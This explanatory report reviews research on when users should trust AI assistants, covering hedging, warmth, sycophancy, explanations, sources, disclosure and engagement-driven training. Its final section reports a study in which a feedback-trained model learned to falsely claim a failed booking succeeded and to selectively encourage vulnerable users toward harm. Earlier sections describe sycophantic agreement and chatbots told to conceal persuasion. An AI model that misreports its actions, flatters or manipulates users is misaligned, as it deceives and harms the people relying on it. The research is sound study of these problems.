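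Few participants knew enough to do better on their own. When they answered the exam questions themselves, they chose the model's answer 82 percent of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent for the model on the same questions.

In a second experiment, with 179 people, the researchers instructed the models to write that they were sure, somewhat sure or not sure of an answer, whatever their internal confidence. Readers were more confident when the wording was surer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4 percent of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 68 percent when it began "I'm fairly sure it's" or simply "I would answer it's", and 96 percent when it began "I am certain it's". The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase, so small differences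 between phrases mean little.

Readers respond strongly to wording, so accurate wording should help them. Steyvers and colleagues reanalyzed their second experiment using only the cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In those cases, readers' estimates were closer to the truth, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This only simulates an assistant that hedges accurately, because no participant used one. Participants' own answers to the exam questions also became no more accurate, because they could tell that an answer was doubtful but didn't have a better one.

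Hedges may help more when people can consult other sources. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source they liked. Most participants also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on half the questions. For some, half the answers included a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". For others, the hedge was impersonal, as in "There is uncertainty, but it seems".

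People who saw first-person hedges were less confident in the system, agreed with it less and got more questions right than people who saw none. An exploratory analysis suggests that they did better because they accepted fewer wrong answers, though they still accepted some. Impersonal hedges had similar but weaker effects, which could have been due to chance.

The researchers added hedges regardless of whether an answer was right, so the hedges didn't show users which answers to doubt. They probably helped because the search engine was no more accurate than chance and participants had other sources. If an assistant is right nine times in ten, random hedges could leave users worse off by making them reject good answers. Microsoft, where most of the research team worked, recommends first-person hedges in its design guidance, but warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and that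 designers should test them with users.

Models have not hedged reliably by default. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work in which models' expressions of confidence and doubt were a poor guide to their accuracy. *Mind the Confidence Gap* (2025) reports that larger models are better calibrated than smaller ones but still overconfident on open-ended questions, while smaller models often give wrong answers with 80 to 100 percent confidence. These results come from older models, including GPT-4o. Newer assistants may hedge more accurately, but users can't tell from the wording alone whether their assistant does.

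### Length

Steyvers and colleagues varied both the confidence and the length of explanations. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. The shortest replies, such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]", gave no reasons and were about nine words long. Readers were more confident in answers with a short explanation than in those with none, and most confident in those with a long one.

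The answer was the same at every length, so longer explanations did not make it more accurate. They didn't help readers tell right answers from wrong ones either. Readers had more confidence in a right answer than in a wrong one 54 percent of the time with long explanations and 57 percent with none, a difference that could easily be chance. A longer explanation gives an expert more to check, but most participants were not experts. One question asked what two carts have in common after they collide and stick together (the answer is their velocity). To someone who has forgotten school physics, a paragraph about momentum sounds equally convincing whichever option it supports.

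Longer replies may be slightly more accurate when nobody sets their length deliberately. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, found that each extra 100 characters in a reply was associated with an error rate 0.32 percentage points lower. An additional 80 words, roughly the difference between GPT-3.5's short and long explanations, would correspond to a drop of only about 1.6 points, which is too little to help anyone decide whether to believe a particular answer.

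### Warmth

A friendly tone mostly affects what users believe about an adviser's motives. Ibrahim and colleagues define a model's warmth as the degree to which its replies lead users to infer good intentions. They take the idea from research on how people judge whether others mean to help or harm them. This inference is unreliable with a chatbot because a company can train a model to be warmer whatever the company's own intentions.

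The researchers trained GPT-4o and four models from Meta, Mistral and Qwen to reply more warmly. For training data, they took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and asked GPT-4o to rewrite them with more empathy, informality and validation of the user's feelings, without changing the meaning or the facts. They then compared each trained model with its original version on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical questions.

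The original models got between 4 and 35 percent of answers wrong, depending on the task. Warmth training raised error rates by an average of 7.4 percentage points, with the largest increase (8.6 points) on medical questions and the smallest (4.9) on trivia. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, well above the average for plain questions. In an example from the Oxford Internet Institute's 2026 summary of the study, most models will confirm that coughing to prevent a heart attack is a hoax, but a warmer one might call it "an interesting response".

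The increase was largest when users were sad or mistaken. When users expressed sadness, the warm models' error rate was 11.9 points higher than the originals'. The difference was 11 points when users stated a wrong belief, and 12.1 when they also expressed an emotion. In one example, a user says she feels down about everything and thinks the Earth is flat. The original model corrects her, while the warm one sympathises and agrees. The difference fell to 5.2 points when users expressed admiration for the model or deferred to it.

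To test whether the training process itself, rather than warmth, had damaged the models, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of them on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. The cold models did about as well as the originals, and one improved slightly. The warm models also kept their scores on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest one's general knowledge score dropped. A company that relied on such tests could miss the problem. Asking for warmth in the system prompt, the standing instructions that users usually don't see, had smaller and less consistent effects than training.

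These results concern models trained to be warm in general, so they don't show that any one assistant's friendlier replies are more likely to be wrong than its other replies. Companies may also use more careful training that preserves accuracy. Ibrahim and colleagues measured accuracy, not users' trust.

In one experiment in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), people read advice in the tone of either a close friend or a machine. Tone alone had no detectable effect on how good they thought the advice was, how capable they thought the AI was or whether they would use it again. Whether the AI took their side had a much larger effect.

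### Agreement

Sycophancy means agreeing with or praising users more than the facts support. It is easy to spot when a user insists that Nice is the capital of France and the assistant agrees. Cheng and colleagues studied a less obvious kind. They call it social sycophancy, and it means affirming the user's actions, views or self-image. For example, if a user says "I think I did something wrong" and the assistant replies that she did what was right for her, it is flattering her even though it disagrees with her.

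To measure how common this is, the researchers first collected thousands of requests for advice and calculated how often 11 models endorsed what the user had done or planned to do, leaving out replies that took no clear position. On average, the models affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. The requests included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The community had decided that each of these posters had, but the models sided with the poster 51 percent of the time. The tests ran between March and August 2025, according to the preprint that Cheng, Lee and colleagues released that year under the same title, so these rates may not describe current assistants.

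Three experiments then tested how such agreement affects people. The 2,405 participants were U.S. residents with an average age of 38. In the first two experiments, they imagined themselves in one of four disputes adapted from the Reddit forum, where the community had blamed the poster but GPT-4o had not. They then read a reply that sided either with them or with the community. The first experiment also varied the reply's tone. In the second, participants were told that the reply came from either an AI or a person, though an AI had written all the replies.

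In the third experiment, 800 people had a live, eight-round conversation with GPT-4o about a conflict from their own lives. The researchers recruited 1,713 people and screened out 881 who could not recall a conflict close enough to one of four examples, such as excluding someone or meddling in another person's business. They instructed one version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite. The agreeable version endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do.

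The table gives the estimated effect of agreement compared with disapproval, in points on scales from 1 to 7 (0 to 7 for the two trust scales). Every effect was statistically significant.

| Outcome in Cheng and colleagues | Imagined dispute, tone varied | Imagined dispute, source varied | Live chat about a real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
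| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the advice | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's capability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of returning with similar questions | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

In the live chats, people who talked to the agreeable model felt about 25 percent more in the right than those who talked to the disapproving one, were 10 percent less willing to apologise, make amends or change their behaviour, and were 13 percent more likely to say they would come back. In letters to the other person in the dispute, 75 percent of those who had read disapproving advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had read agreeable advice. One reason may be that the agreeable replies mentioned the other person and their point of view less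 often.

Agreement raised trust in the adviser's integrity about as much as trust in its capability. The integrity scale measures whether users see the adviser as truthful, genuine and full of goodwill, which is close to trusting its motives. One flattering conversation can change a user's view of an assistant's motives, even though a long run of right answers should barely change it. Agreeableness is a poor reason to trust the company, since a company that cared only about bringing users back would also have reason to make its assistant agreeable.

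Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral adviser, because participants tended to read neutral replies as mild approval. The results therefore show that people prefer an adviser that backs them to one that condemns them. Some of the difference may reflect dislike of the disapproving model, which in the live chats had instructions to find fault whatever the user had done. A tactful adviser that took both sides seriously might have earned as much trust as the flattering one, or more. The researchers asked participants immediately after a single conversation whether they would return, and did not track whether anyone did.

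People trusted the same reply more when they thought a person had written it, but agreement swayed their view of the dispute just as much when they thought an AI had written it. Agreement swayed them more if they considered the adviser objective. In the preprint by Cheng and colleagues, participants described the agreeable and disapproving models as fair or objective about equally often.

### When flattery lowers trust

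Other experiments suggest instead that agreement can lower trust. *Flattering to Deceive* (Carro, 2024) asked 100 people three factual questions, such as the month in which Napoleon died. Participants gave their own answer, checked it with a chatbot and then gave a final answer. They had to use the chatbot for the first question but not for the other two. Of the 50 people who used ordinary ChatGPT, 47 consulted it and took its answer every time, compared with 29 of the 50 who used a version built to agree with whatever they had said.

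The second figure is weak evidence of whether people believed the agreeable chatbot. The chatbot repeated their own guess, so their final answer would usually be the same whether they followed it or ignored it. The figure mostly measures how many people chose to keep asking. Carro also excluded 70 of 170 participants, some because the chatbot had failed to flatter them, and describes the flattery as highly exaggerated.

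Participants also rated their trust before and after using the chatbot. Trust rose among those who used ordinary ChatGPT and fell among those who used the flattering version, but the fall was statistically significant only for people who learned the correct answers (p = 0.0016, compared with 0.26 for the rest). Carro nevertheless concludes that flattery reduces trust whether or not people can check the answers. Participants' comments give this some support. Of the sixteen people who never saw the correct answers and kept using the flattering chatbot to the end, fifteen called its answers unreliable and inaccurate, and twelve said this was because it agreed with them. The groups were too small to show how much of the distrust came from seeing the correct answers and how much from noticing the flattery.

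In an experiment with 224 people, Sun (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, varied whether a chatbot was complimentary or neutral, and whether it shifted its position toward the user's or kept its own. Shifting toward the user made the complimentary chatbot seem less authentic and reduced trust in it, but made the neutral chatbot seem more authentic and increased trust. Perhaps compliments make a change of position look like flattery rather than an honest response to a good argument.

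Cheng and colleagues also found that agreement raised trust in the adviser's integrity less when the reply sounded like it came from a close friend, although friendliness alone had little effect in their experiment. An assistant that is already friendly may therefore gain less trust by agreeing with its users, while agreement from a dry, formal one may earn it more trust than it deserves.

Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the remaining conflict. Carro's participants knew they were guessing and turned to the chatbot for a correction, so they had reason to be suspicious when it endorsed whatever they had written. Someone describing a quarrel with her sister usually thinks she has a good case, so an adviser who agrees may simply seem perceptive. Anyone can also look up the date of Napoleon's death, but not who was right in a quarrel.

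The studies also compared flattery with different alternatives. Carro compared a flattering model with ordinary ChatGPT, which gave people the help they had asked for, while Cheng and colleagues compared one with a model that told people they had behaved badly. Unsurprisingly, flattery did worse against ordinary ChatGPT than against the critical model.

Together, these experiments suggest that flattery lowers trust when people notice it and want a fact, and raises trust when they mistake it for an independent opinion on something they can't check. Personal advice usually falls into the second category. Jones and colleagues also found that flattery tended to accompany successful persuasion in their quiz conversations.

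### Which cues are informative

An assistant's agreement is weaker evidence that a user is right the more often the assistant agrees with people who are wrong. The models Cheng and colleagues tested sided with 51 percent of the posters whom the Reddit community had blamed. Suppose an assistant like these also sides with 90 percent of people who are in the right (an invented figure), and a user thinks she is equally likely to be right or wrong. If the assistant takes her side, the chance that she is right rises only from 50 to 64 percent, but if it tells her she is wrong, the chance falls to 17 percent. Criticism from an agreeable assistant is therefore much stronger evidence than its approval, even though the criticism probably makes users trust the assistant less.

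An admission of doubt can also be informative if the assistant expresses doubt more often when it is wrong. A user can test this by looking up a few hedged answers and a few confident ones. Until then, a confident tone deserves little weight, because the models in these studies often sounded surer than they should have. She can infer almost nothing about whether an answer is right from its length, and nothing from its warmth within a single conversation. Warmth is also weak evidence of good motives, because a company can train any model to sound kind.

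Users have some control over how much an assistant agrees with them. In tests by Ibrahim and colleagues, even the original models made more mistakes when the question included the user's wrong belief. Someone who asks whether coughing can stop a heart attack is more likely to get the right answer if she doesn't mention that she thinks it can.

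## When transparency builds trust and when it misleads

Besides its manner, an assistant can give users four kinds of information to judge it by, all of which people call transparency. When the woman with the car loan asks whether to pay it down early, the assistant can show the arithmetic behind its recommendation (reasons), display a score of 85 percent (confidence), link to the lender's page on early-repayment fees (sources), or tell her that its maker earns a commission when customers refinance (disclosure of interest). Reasons, confidence and sources mainly help her judge whether the advice is right, while disclosure of interest helps her judge whose interests it serves.

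An explanation can raise trust without helping people tell good answers from bad ones. It may lead them to accept every answer more readily, which may also raise their accuracy if the assistant is usually right. To show that transparency improves calibration, a study has to include wrong answers and compare how often people accept them with how often they accept right ones.

### Reasons and the cost of checking

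By 2020, several studies had reported that people make better decisions when an AI system explains its recommendations. Bansal, Wu and colleagues pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) that the AI in these studies was more accurate than the people it was helping. In one study, people classified hotel reviews as genuine or fake with 51 percent accuracy on their own and 75 percent with the AI's help, while the AI alone was 87 percent accurate. Even a poor explanation would have raised people's accuracy if it made them follow the AI more often.

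The researchers therefore ran experiments in which people and AI were about equally accurate. Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82 percent of the time and the AI 84 percent. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence score were right 89 percent of the time. Accuracy was 88 percent when the words that had most influenced the AI's answer were also highlighted.

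Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was right. When the AI was wrong, people who saw explanations did worse on the beer reviews and the logic questions. They did better on the book reviews, perhaps because most people could see the AI's mistakes there themselves.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they stand to gain. A simple version of the argument starts with a user who would lose *L* from a wrong answer, and an assistant that is wrong with probability *p*. Working out the answer herself costs her *S* in time and effort, and checking the assistant's explanation costs her *C*. If either method would reveal any error, both are worth *p* × *L* to her. Without an explanation, she checks only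 if *S* is less than that. An explanation therefore changes whether she checks only if

C < p × L < S

Suppose a wrong answer would cost a user $100 and the assistant is wrong one time in ten, so checking is worth $10 to her. If solving the problem herself would take $30 worth of her time and checking the explanation would take $4 worth, the explanation leads her to check. If checking the explanation would instead take $15 worth, she accepts the answer unchecked. If she could solve the problem herself for $5, she would have checked the answer even without an explanation, so the $4 explanation saves her $1 but catches no additional errors.

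The researchers tested their argument in five studies with 731 people, who had to find the exit from a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was wrong one time in five. Some participants also saw its route highlighted on the maze, and when the exit was wrong, the route went through a wall. In the first study, highlighting the route had no detectable effect on how often people accepted wrong exits in small or medium mazes. In the largest mazes, which were 50 squares on each side, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong exits and were more accurate overall, so the explanation helped them judge when to trust the AI and did not simply make them more suspicious.

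The other studies varied the effort required and the reward. A route written out in words ("left, up, right, up") was harder to follow and did not reduce acceptance of wrong exits in medium mazes. People accepted wrong exits less often when they were paid more for right answers.

Mazes are a favourable case, because every wrong explanation contained a flaw that anyone could find by tracing the route. A wrong explanation of why a drug is safe may have no such visible flaw. The argument also implies that people will check a better assistant less. If it were wrong only one time in a hundred, checking would be worth $1 to the user in the example, and she would reasonably skip even the $4 check. She would then miss the few errors that remained.

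### Misleading explanations

Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, tested whether a persuasive explanation can keep people trusting a wrong answer. They showed 205 people 40 exam questions each, with an AI's answer and an explanation for each question. Ten answers were right and 30 were wrong. The researchers had a language model write the explanations, and varied the kind of reasoning, the evidence, the tone and the layout through their instructions to it. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and said what they had based it on.

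Participants said they had relied on the explanation about 65 percent of the time. In those cases, trust averaged 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones, a difference small enough to be chance. When they relied on their own knowledge, the averages were 4.47 and 5.76. The paper's main claim, that misleading explanations preserve nearly all of people's trust, is based on the first pair of averages. Across all questions, participants trusted right answers roughly 0.4 points more than wrong ones, so they were not completely fooled.

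The most persuasive misleading explanations resembled expert writing. Citations and statistics raised trust in nearly every subject, and a neutral tone usually did better than flattery or sympathy. One of the most effective combinations used step-by-step reasoning, citations or statistics, a neutral tone and visual emphasis. Rankings of particular combinations are less reliable than these general patterns because each of the 126 combinations received only about 65 ratings.

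How closely people's trust matched accuracy depended heavily on the difficulty of the question. On easy questions, trust averaged 3.69 for wrong answers and 4.98 for right ones, but on hard questions people trusted wrong answers slightly more than right ones. They also trusted wrong answers more in biology and health (5.10 and 4.76) and in business, but much less in mathematics and logic (3.95 and 4.98). How hard an answer is to check may partly explain these differences, since a reader can follow a step in a calculation but would have to find a cited paper to know whether it supports the claim. This doesn't obviously explain why people were also good at doubting wrong answers in politics and history.

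Trust differed least between right and wrong answers among young people and those with less education. Among 18- to 24-year-olds, trust was 0.14 points lower for wrong answers, compared with 1.07 points among people aged 65 and over, a small group. The gap was 0.19 points for people without a bachelor's degree and 0.56 for those with one.

Fan and colleagues also describe people who strongly trusted AI at the start as especially vulnerable. These people did rate wrong answers higher than other groups did, at 4.61 on average. But they rated right answers 5.78, and this 1.17-point difference was the largest of any starting level of trust. So although they trusted too much overall, they were the best at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Telling them to trust AI less would lower both ratings but might not help them distinguish the two.

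Trust declined slowly as the errors accumulated, from an average of about 4.9 at the start to 4.5 near the end. In the researchers' statistical model, trust fell by 0.005 points per question, or 0.2 over the whole session. Whether the previous answer was right or wrong had no detectable effect on trust in the current one.

Trust appeared to fall much faster after a run of detected errors, from 4.1 after one to about 2.0 after ten. But the researchers counted an error as detected whenever a participant rated their trust at 3 or below, and anyone who gave ten such ratings in a row was probably inclined to give low ratings anyway. Participants also rated their trust without having to act on the answers, so the experiment is better evidence of misplaced trust than of misplaced reliance.

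### Displayed confidence

A number on the screen can show a model's internal confidence directly, but a spoken hedge such as "I'm not sure" may have little to do with it. In the experiments by Bansal and colleagues, everyone who had the AI's help saw its confidence score. They did better than people working alone, but the gain could have come from the AI's answers, its scores or both. Adding explanations to the scores brought no significant improvement.

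Some participants used the scores sensibly. In the comments the researchers analysed, 90 participants mentioned the scores, and about a quarter of them said they trusted the AI only above some cut-off. If a score of 80 percent means that the AI is right 80 percent of the time, a user should follow it whenever the score exceeds her own chance of being right. People judging beer reviews without the AI were right 82 percent of the time, and the average reported cut-off for that task was 83 percent. Only a few people gave a figure, so the close match may be chance.

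The researchers also tried using the AI's low confidence to prompt more thought. Participants always saw the reasons for the AI's answer, and when its confidence was low, they also saw reasons for the alternative. They then agreed with the AI less often in the low-confidence cases, but their final decisions were not significantly more accurate, perhaps because they, like the readers in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments, had no better answer of their own.

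These systems classified reviews and answered multiple-choice questions, so a single percentage could express the confidence in each answer. A chatbot's advice on a car loan contains several claims, which may deserve different levels of confidence. A score for the whole reply could be accurate on average and still not reveal that the repayment fee is wrong.

### Sources and contradictions

Links let users check an answer without solving the problem themselves. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 American adults difficult yes-or-no questions, along with answers from a fictional chatbot called Theta. Each answer was either right or wrong and came with an explanation, three links, both or neither. The table shows how often people gave the same answer as Theta.

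| What came with Theta's answer | Agreement when right | Agreement when wrong | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% | −11 |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% | −5 |
| Links | 73% | 68% | +5 |
| Explanation and links | 80% | 77% | +3 |

Without explanations or links, people agreed more with the wrong answers than the right ones because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. Links raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, which is direct evidence of better calibration. But people with links still accepted about two-thirds of the wrong answers.

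Whether links or explanations help more depends on how often the assistant is right. If people treated each kind of answer as they did in this experiment, and the assistant were right half the time, they would answer 53 percent of questions correctly with links alone and 48 percent with explanations alone. If the assistant were right 90 percent of the time, they would answer 69 percent correctly with links and 72 percent with explanations. Explanations can therefore improve decisions overall while making errors harder to catch.

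People opened at least one link for about 28 percent of answers that came without an explanation. With an explanation, they did so for 25 percent of right answers and 22 percent of wrong ones, so they showed no sign of checking wrong answers more often than right ones. Paid participants who know a study is about finding correct answers may open more links than people do at home. In the earlier experiment by Kim, Liao and colleagues on medical questions, participants rarely opened the links.

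Links may influence people who never open them. When Theta's answer was wrong and had no explanation, adding links raised the average rating of its justification from 2.8 to 3.9 out of 7. Several participants said that the mere presence of sources made an answer more credible.

The links in this experiment were also unusually good. The researchers took them from the search assistant Perplexity and found them all real, relevant and generally accurate. Kim and colleagues cite an evaluation in which AI search engines often gave inaccurate sources and made statements that the sources didn't support. An irrelevant link could add as much credibility to an answer without helping the user check it.

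People also accepted wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself, as three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers did. One contained the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. The researchers did not assign the contradictions at random, so those three questions may have differed from the rest in other ways. A contradiction between two numbers in the same paragraph is also among the easiest errors to check.

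### Visible correction

A service can also let users see an AI system checking a human expert's work. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) had 157 people play a student planning courses with a human adviser in a simulated chat. In some versions, the adviser missed an invalid course, then either found the mistake in a rule book, asked an AI assistant to check the plan, or received an automatic warning from the assistant. Every participant ended up with a valid schedule.

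The mistake lowered trust in the adviser even though it was always corrected. When no AI was involved, participants rated the adviser's trustworthiness at 85 out of 100 without a mistake and 64 with one. When the adviser asked the AI to check, the ratings were 83 and 67. Participants were also less willing to return to an adviser who had made a mistake. This drop was smallest when the AI issued an automatic warning, but the differences between the three kinds of correction could easily be due to chance. The study was too small to rule out a modest effect.

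Catching the mistake did not detectably increase participants' trust in the AI. This may be reasonable, because one success should raise trust only slightly, and participants never saw the AI make an error or explain how it found the problem.

The study measured trust and willingness to return, not whether people relied on advice at the right times, because every schedule was valid and nobody could verify it. Its results still matter for professionals who use AI to check their work, because a visible correction protects the client from a mistake but also reveals that the professional made it.

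### Disclosure of interest

Disclosing a conflict of interest can leave people more misled, even though it ought to help them allow for the conflict. In an experiment by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), human advisers who disclosed a conflict gave more biased advice than those who did not, and listeners discounted the advice too little to make up for the difference.

Disclosing a conflict of interest can leave the listener worse off. Suppose an adviser earns more when a listener overestimates the value of a jar of coins that holds $20 (all figures here are invented). Without disclosure, the adviser suggests $24, and the listener believes it and guesses $4 too high. With disclosure, the adviser suggests $29, and the listener subtracts $3 and guesses $6 too high. The listener rightly trusts the adviser less but makes a larger error. Advisers may exaggerate more after disclosure because they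 expect listeners to discount their advice, or because they feel that a listener who has been warned can look after himself.

Disclosure can be unhelpful in other ways. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) cite research in which disclosure made people feel more pressure to follow advice they distrusted, and research in which people recognised manipulation but didn't change what they did. Disclosure tends to help more when people learn something new from it about an adviser's purpose. It adds little when that purpose is already obvious, as when a salesman discloses that he wants a sale.

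For *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. It was instructed to persuade people with facts and evidence and to conceal that it was trying to persuade them. The experiment took place in July 2026, just before the European Union began requiring chatbots to identify themselves as AI. One group saw no notice, and another saw a prominent label about AI-generated content. A third saw the label and the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its purpose.

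The conversation shifted people's attitudes toward the policy by 12.6 points out of 100 when they saw no notice, 13.1 points when they saw the AI label, and only 6.3 points when they had read the instructions. Almost everyone who saw the label remembered it, but it didn't reduce the shift, probably because it gave them no new information. At least 98 percent of people in each group knew they had been talking to an AI.

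This experiment tested only how listeners respond to disclosure. The chatbot behaved the same way in every group and had no information about which notice people had seen, so it couldn't exaggerate more after a disclosure the way the human advisers did. A company could respond to a disclosure rule by making its assistant push harder.

The experiment also measured influence rather than accuracy. Policy questions have no set of correct answers to check against, and some of the people who resisted the chatbot may have dismissed good evidence. They rated it as more manipulative and about five points colder, and thought worse of the campaign behind it. Those judgements were fair, because the chatbot had been told to conceal its aim, but they don't show that people had become better at weighing its arguments.

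Smith and colleagues went further by warning people during the conversation. Their interface, DISARM, names the tactics in an assistant's replies, such as flattery or false scarcity, and the hidden incentive each may serve. In an experiment, 488 people sought advice, with or without these warnings, from an assistant that had a harmful hidden objective. Those who saw the warnings moved 78 percent less toward the assistant's objective. They also rated the assistant as less reliable, less ethical and less well-intentioned.

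Participants were right to resist here because the objective was harmful. But they all talked to a manipulative assistant, so we can't tell from this experiment whether similar warnings would turn people against an honest one. In an earlier trial with 12 people, participants used short labels beneath individual replies but mostly ignored a side panel that listed every tactic. The warnings also added little when the manipulation was obvious.

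A brief notice about the use of AI can change readers' behaviour without lowering their trust. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), 40 people read news stories with no notice, a one-line notice or a detailed one. Only the detailed notice reduced their trust, but both made them check sources more often. The experiment was small, and the notices covered how journalists had produced the stories, not who stood to gain. More checking is promising, but it improves calibration only if readers then reject the false stories and believe the true ones.

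A disclosure depends on the honesty of the company that writes it, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr argue that the law should make disclosures binding and open to audit. They also warn that people may get used to disclosures. A commission on refinancing affects only some of an assistant's advice, so a notice can appear with just that advice. A company that profits from longer conversations has an interest in how every reply ends, so a notice would have to appear beneath each one, and users would soon stop reading it.

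## How an assistant comes to be tuned for engagement

A company has to judge its assistant by something it can record, and most of what it can record is how much people use it. Suppose two assistants solve the same problem for a user. The solution is worth 10 to her, and each turn of the conversation (her message and the reply) takes time and effort worth 0.5. The first assistant takes 3 turns, so she gains 10 − 1.5 = 8.5. The second takes 8 turns, so she gains 10 − 4 = 6. A company that counts messages would prefer the second assistant, although it serves her worse.

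A longer conversation can also be better for the user. The five extra turns subtract 2.5 for the user, so the longer conversation is better if it improves the solution by more than that, perhaps by turning up a repayment fee that the shorter one missed. The company counts eight turns whether or not the improvement is that large.

### When more use means more benefit

The user in this example makes sensible choices and has a slow assistant. People also keep doing things that, on reflection, they would rather have stopped. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models this behaviour mathematically for feeds of posts and videos. It compares a platform to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips and refills it, when the guest was hoping he would take it away.

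The model treats each user as two decision-makers, one impulsive and one considered, and takes the considered one's preferences as what the user really wants. She looks at one item after another, and four quantities determine how the visit goes:

- *v* is the average value of an item to her considered self, as long as it still wants more.
- *W* is the value of whatever else she could do with the time.
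- *q* is the chance, after each item, that her considered self still wants more.
- *p* is the chance that an item hooks her impulsive self, which then moves on to the next item before her considered self has a say. Kleinberg and colleagues call this moreishness.

At first her considered self is interested. This lasts for 1/(1 − q) items on average, and she gains v − W from each. Once she has had enough, she still can't leave until an item fails to hook her. That takes another p/(1 − p) items on average, each of which costs her *W* and gives her nothing. Adding the two phases together gives

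expected items per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected benefit per visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the expected benefit is negative, she doesn't open the app. The table gives worked examples using invented values, with *W* set to 1.

| Content | v | q | p | Items per visit | Benefit per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 3 | 0.75 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Holds her considered interest for longer | 3 | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
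| More moreish | 3 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 5 | 7 |
| More moreish and more valuable | 3.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 5 | 9 |
| As moreish as she will tolerate | 3 | 0.75 | 8/9 | 12 | 0 |

Three of these changes lengthen the visit from four items to five. Two of them leave the user better off and one leaves her worse off, but a platform that measures only visit length can't tell them apart. If it responds by making its content increasingly moreish, visits grow to 12 items while her benefit falls to zero. With any further increase, she quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness changes, visits are always longest at the level where the user's benefit is zero. They suggest that this is why some of a platform's heaviest users abruptly delete their accounts.

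In the model, the platform's goal is to make its users happy, with no regard for profit. It fails because it treats whatever people do as what they want. A company could therefore end up with an engagement-seeking assistant even if no one there intended to exploit users.

Session length is probably an even worse guide for assistants than for feeds. In a feed without moreish content, longer visits usually mean happier users, but an assistant can shorten its conversations by settling questions sooner. Suppose an assistant replaced four replies worth 3 each with a single reply worth 12. The visit would be shorter, but the user's benefit, after subtracting 1 for each reply, would rise from 8 to 11.

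### Training on users' ratings

Engagement can influence a model most directly through its training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how ChatGPT is trained. The model writes replies to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The signals cover things like whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. Clicks on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons can supply the last of these, and users provide them for free. But users can rate only what they can see, and they usually click before they have acted on the advice.

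Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what a model learns from such ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all their scenarios. Other language models played users who talked to it and rated its replies. The researchers then trained it on the best-rated and worst-rated conversations and repeated the process.

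Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one scenario, the model tried to book a ticket for the user, but the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the failure and tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted it. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk users out of the trip by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. In therapy-style conversations, it learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs, steal or hurt someone.

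These simulated users all rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic for therapy, so the researchers repeated the therapy scenario with only 2 percent of users rewarding harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users from background information about each user, and it gave everyone else appropriate advice. Encouraging everyone would have lost the approval of the other 98 percent, so the model could get the highest score only by treating the two groups differently. It treated them differently even when the background information didn't describe the vulnerable users as gullible.

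Paid raters are harder to target in this way than users, because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its reply. Users reveal a good deal about themselves in their messages, and an assistant with memory may have months of those messages.

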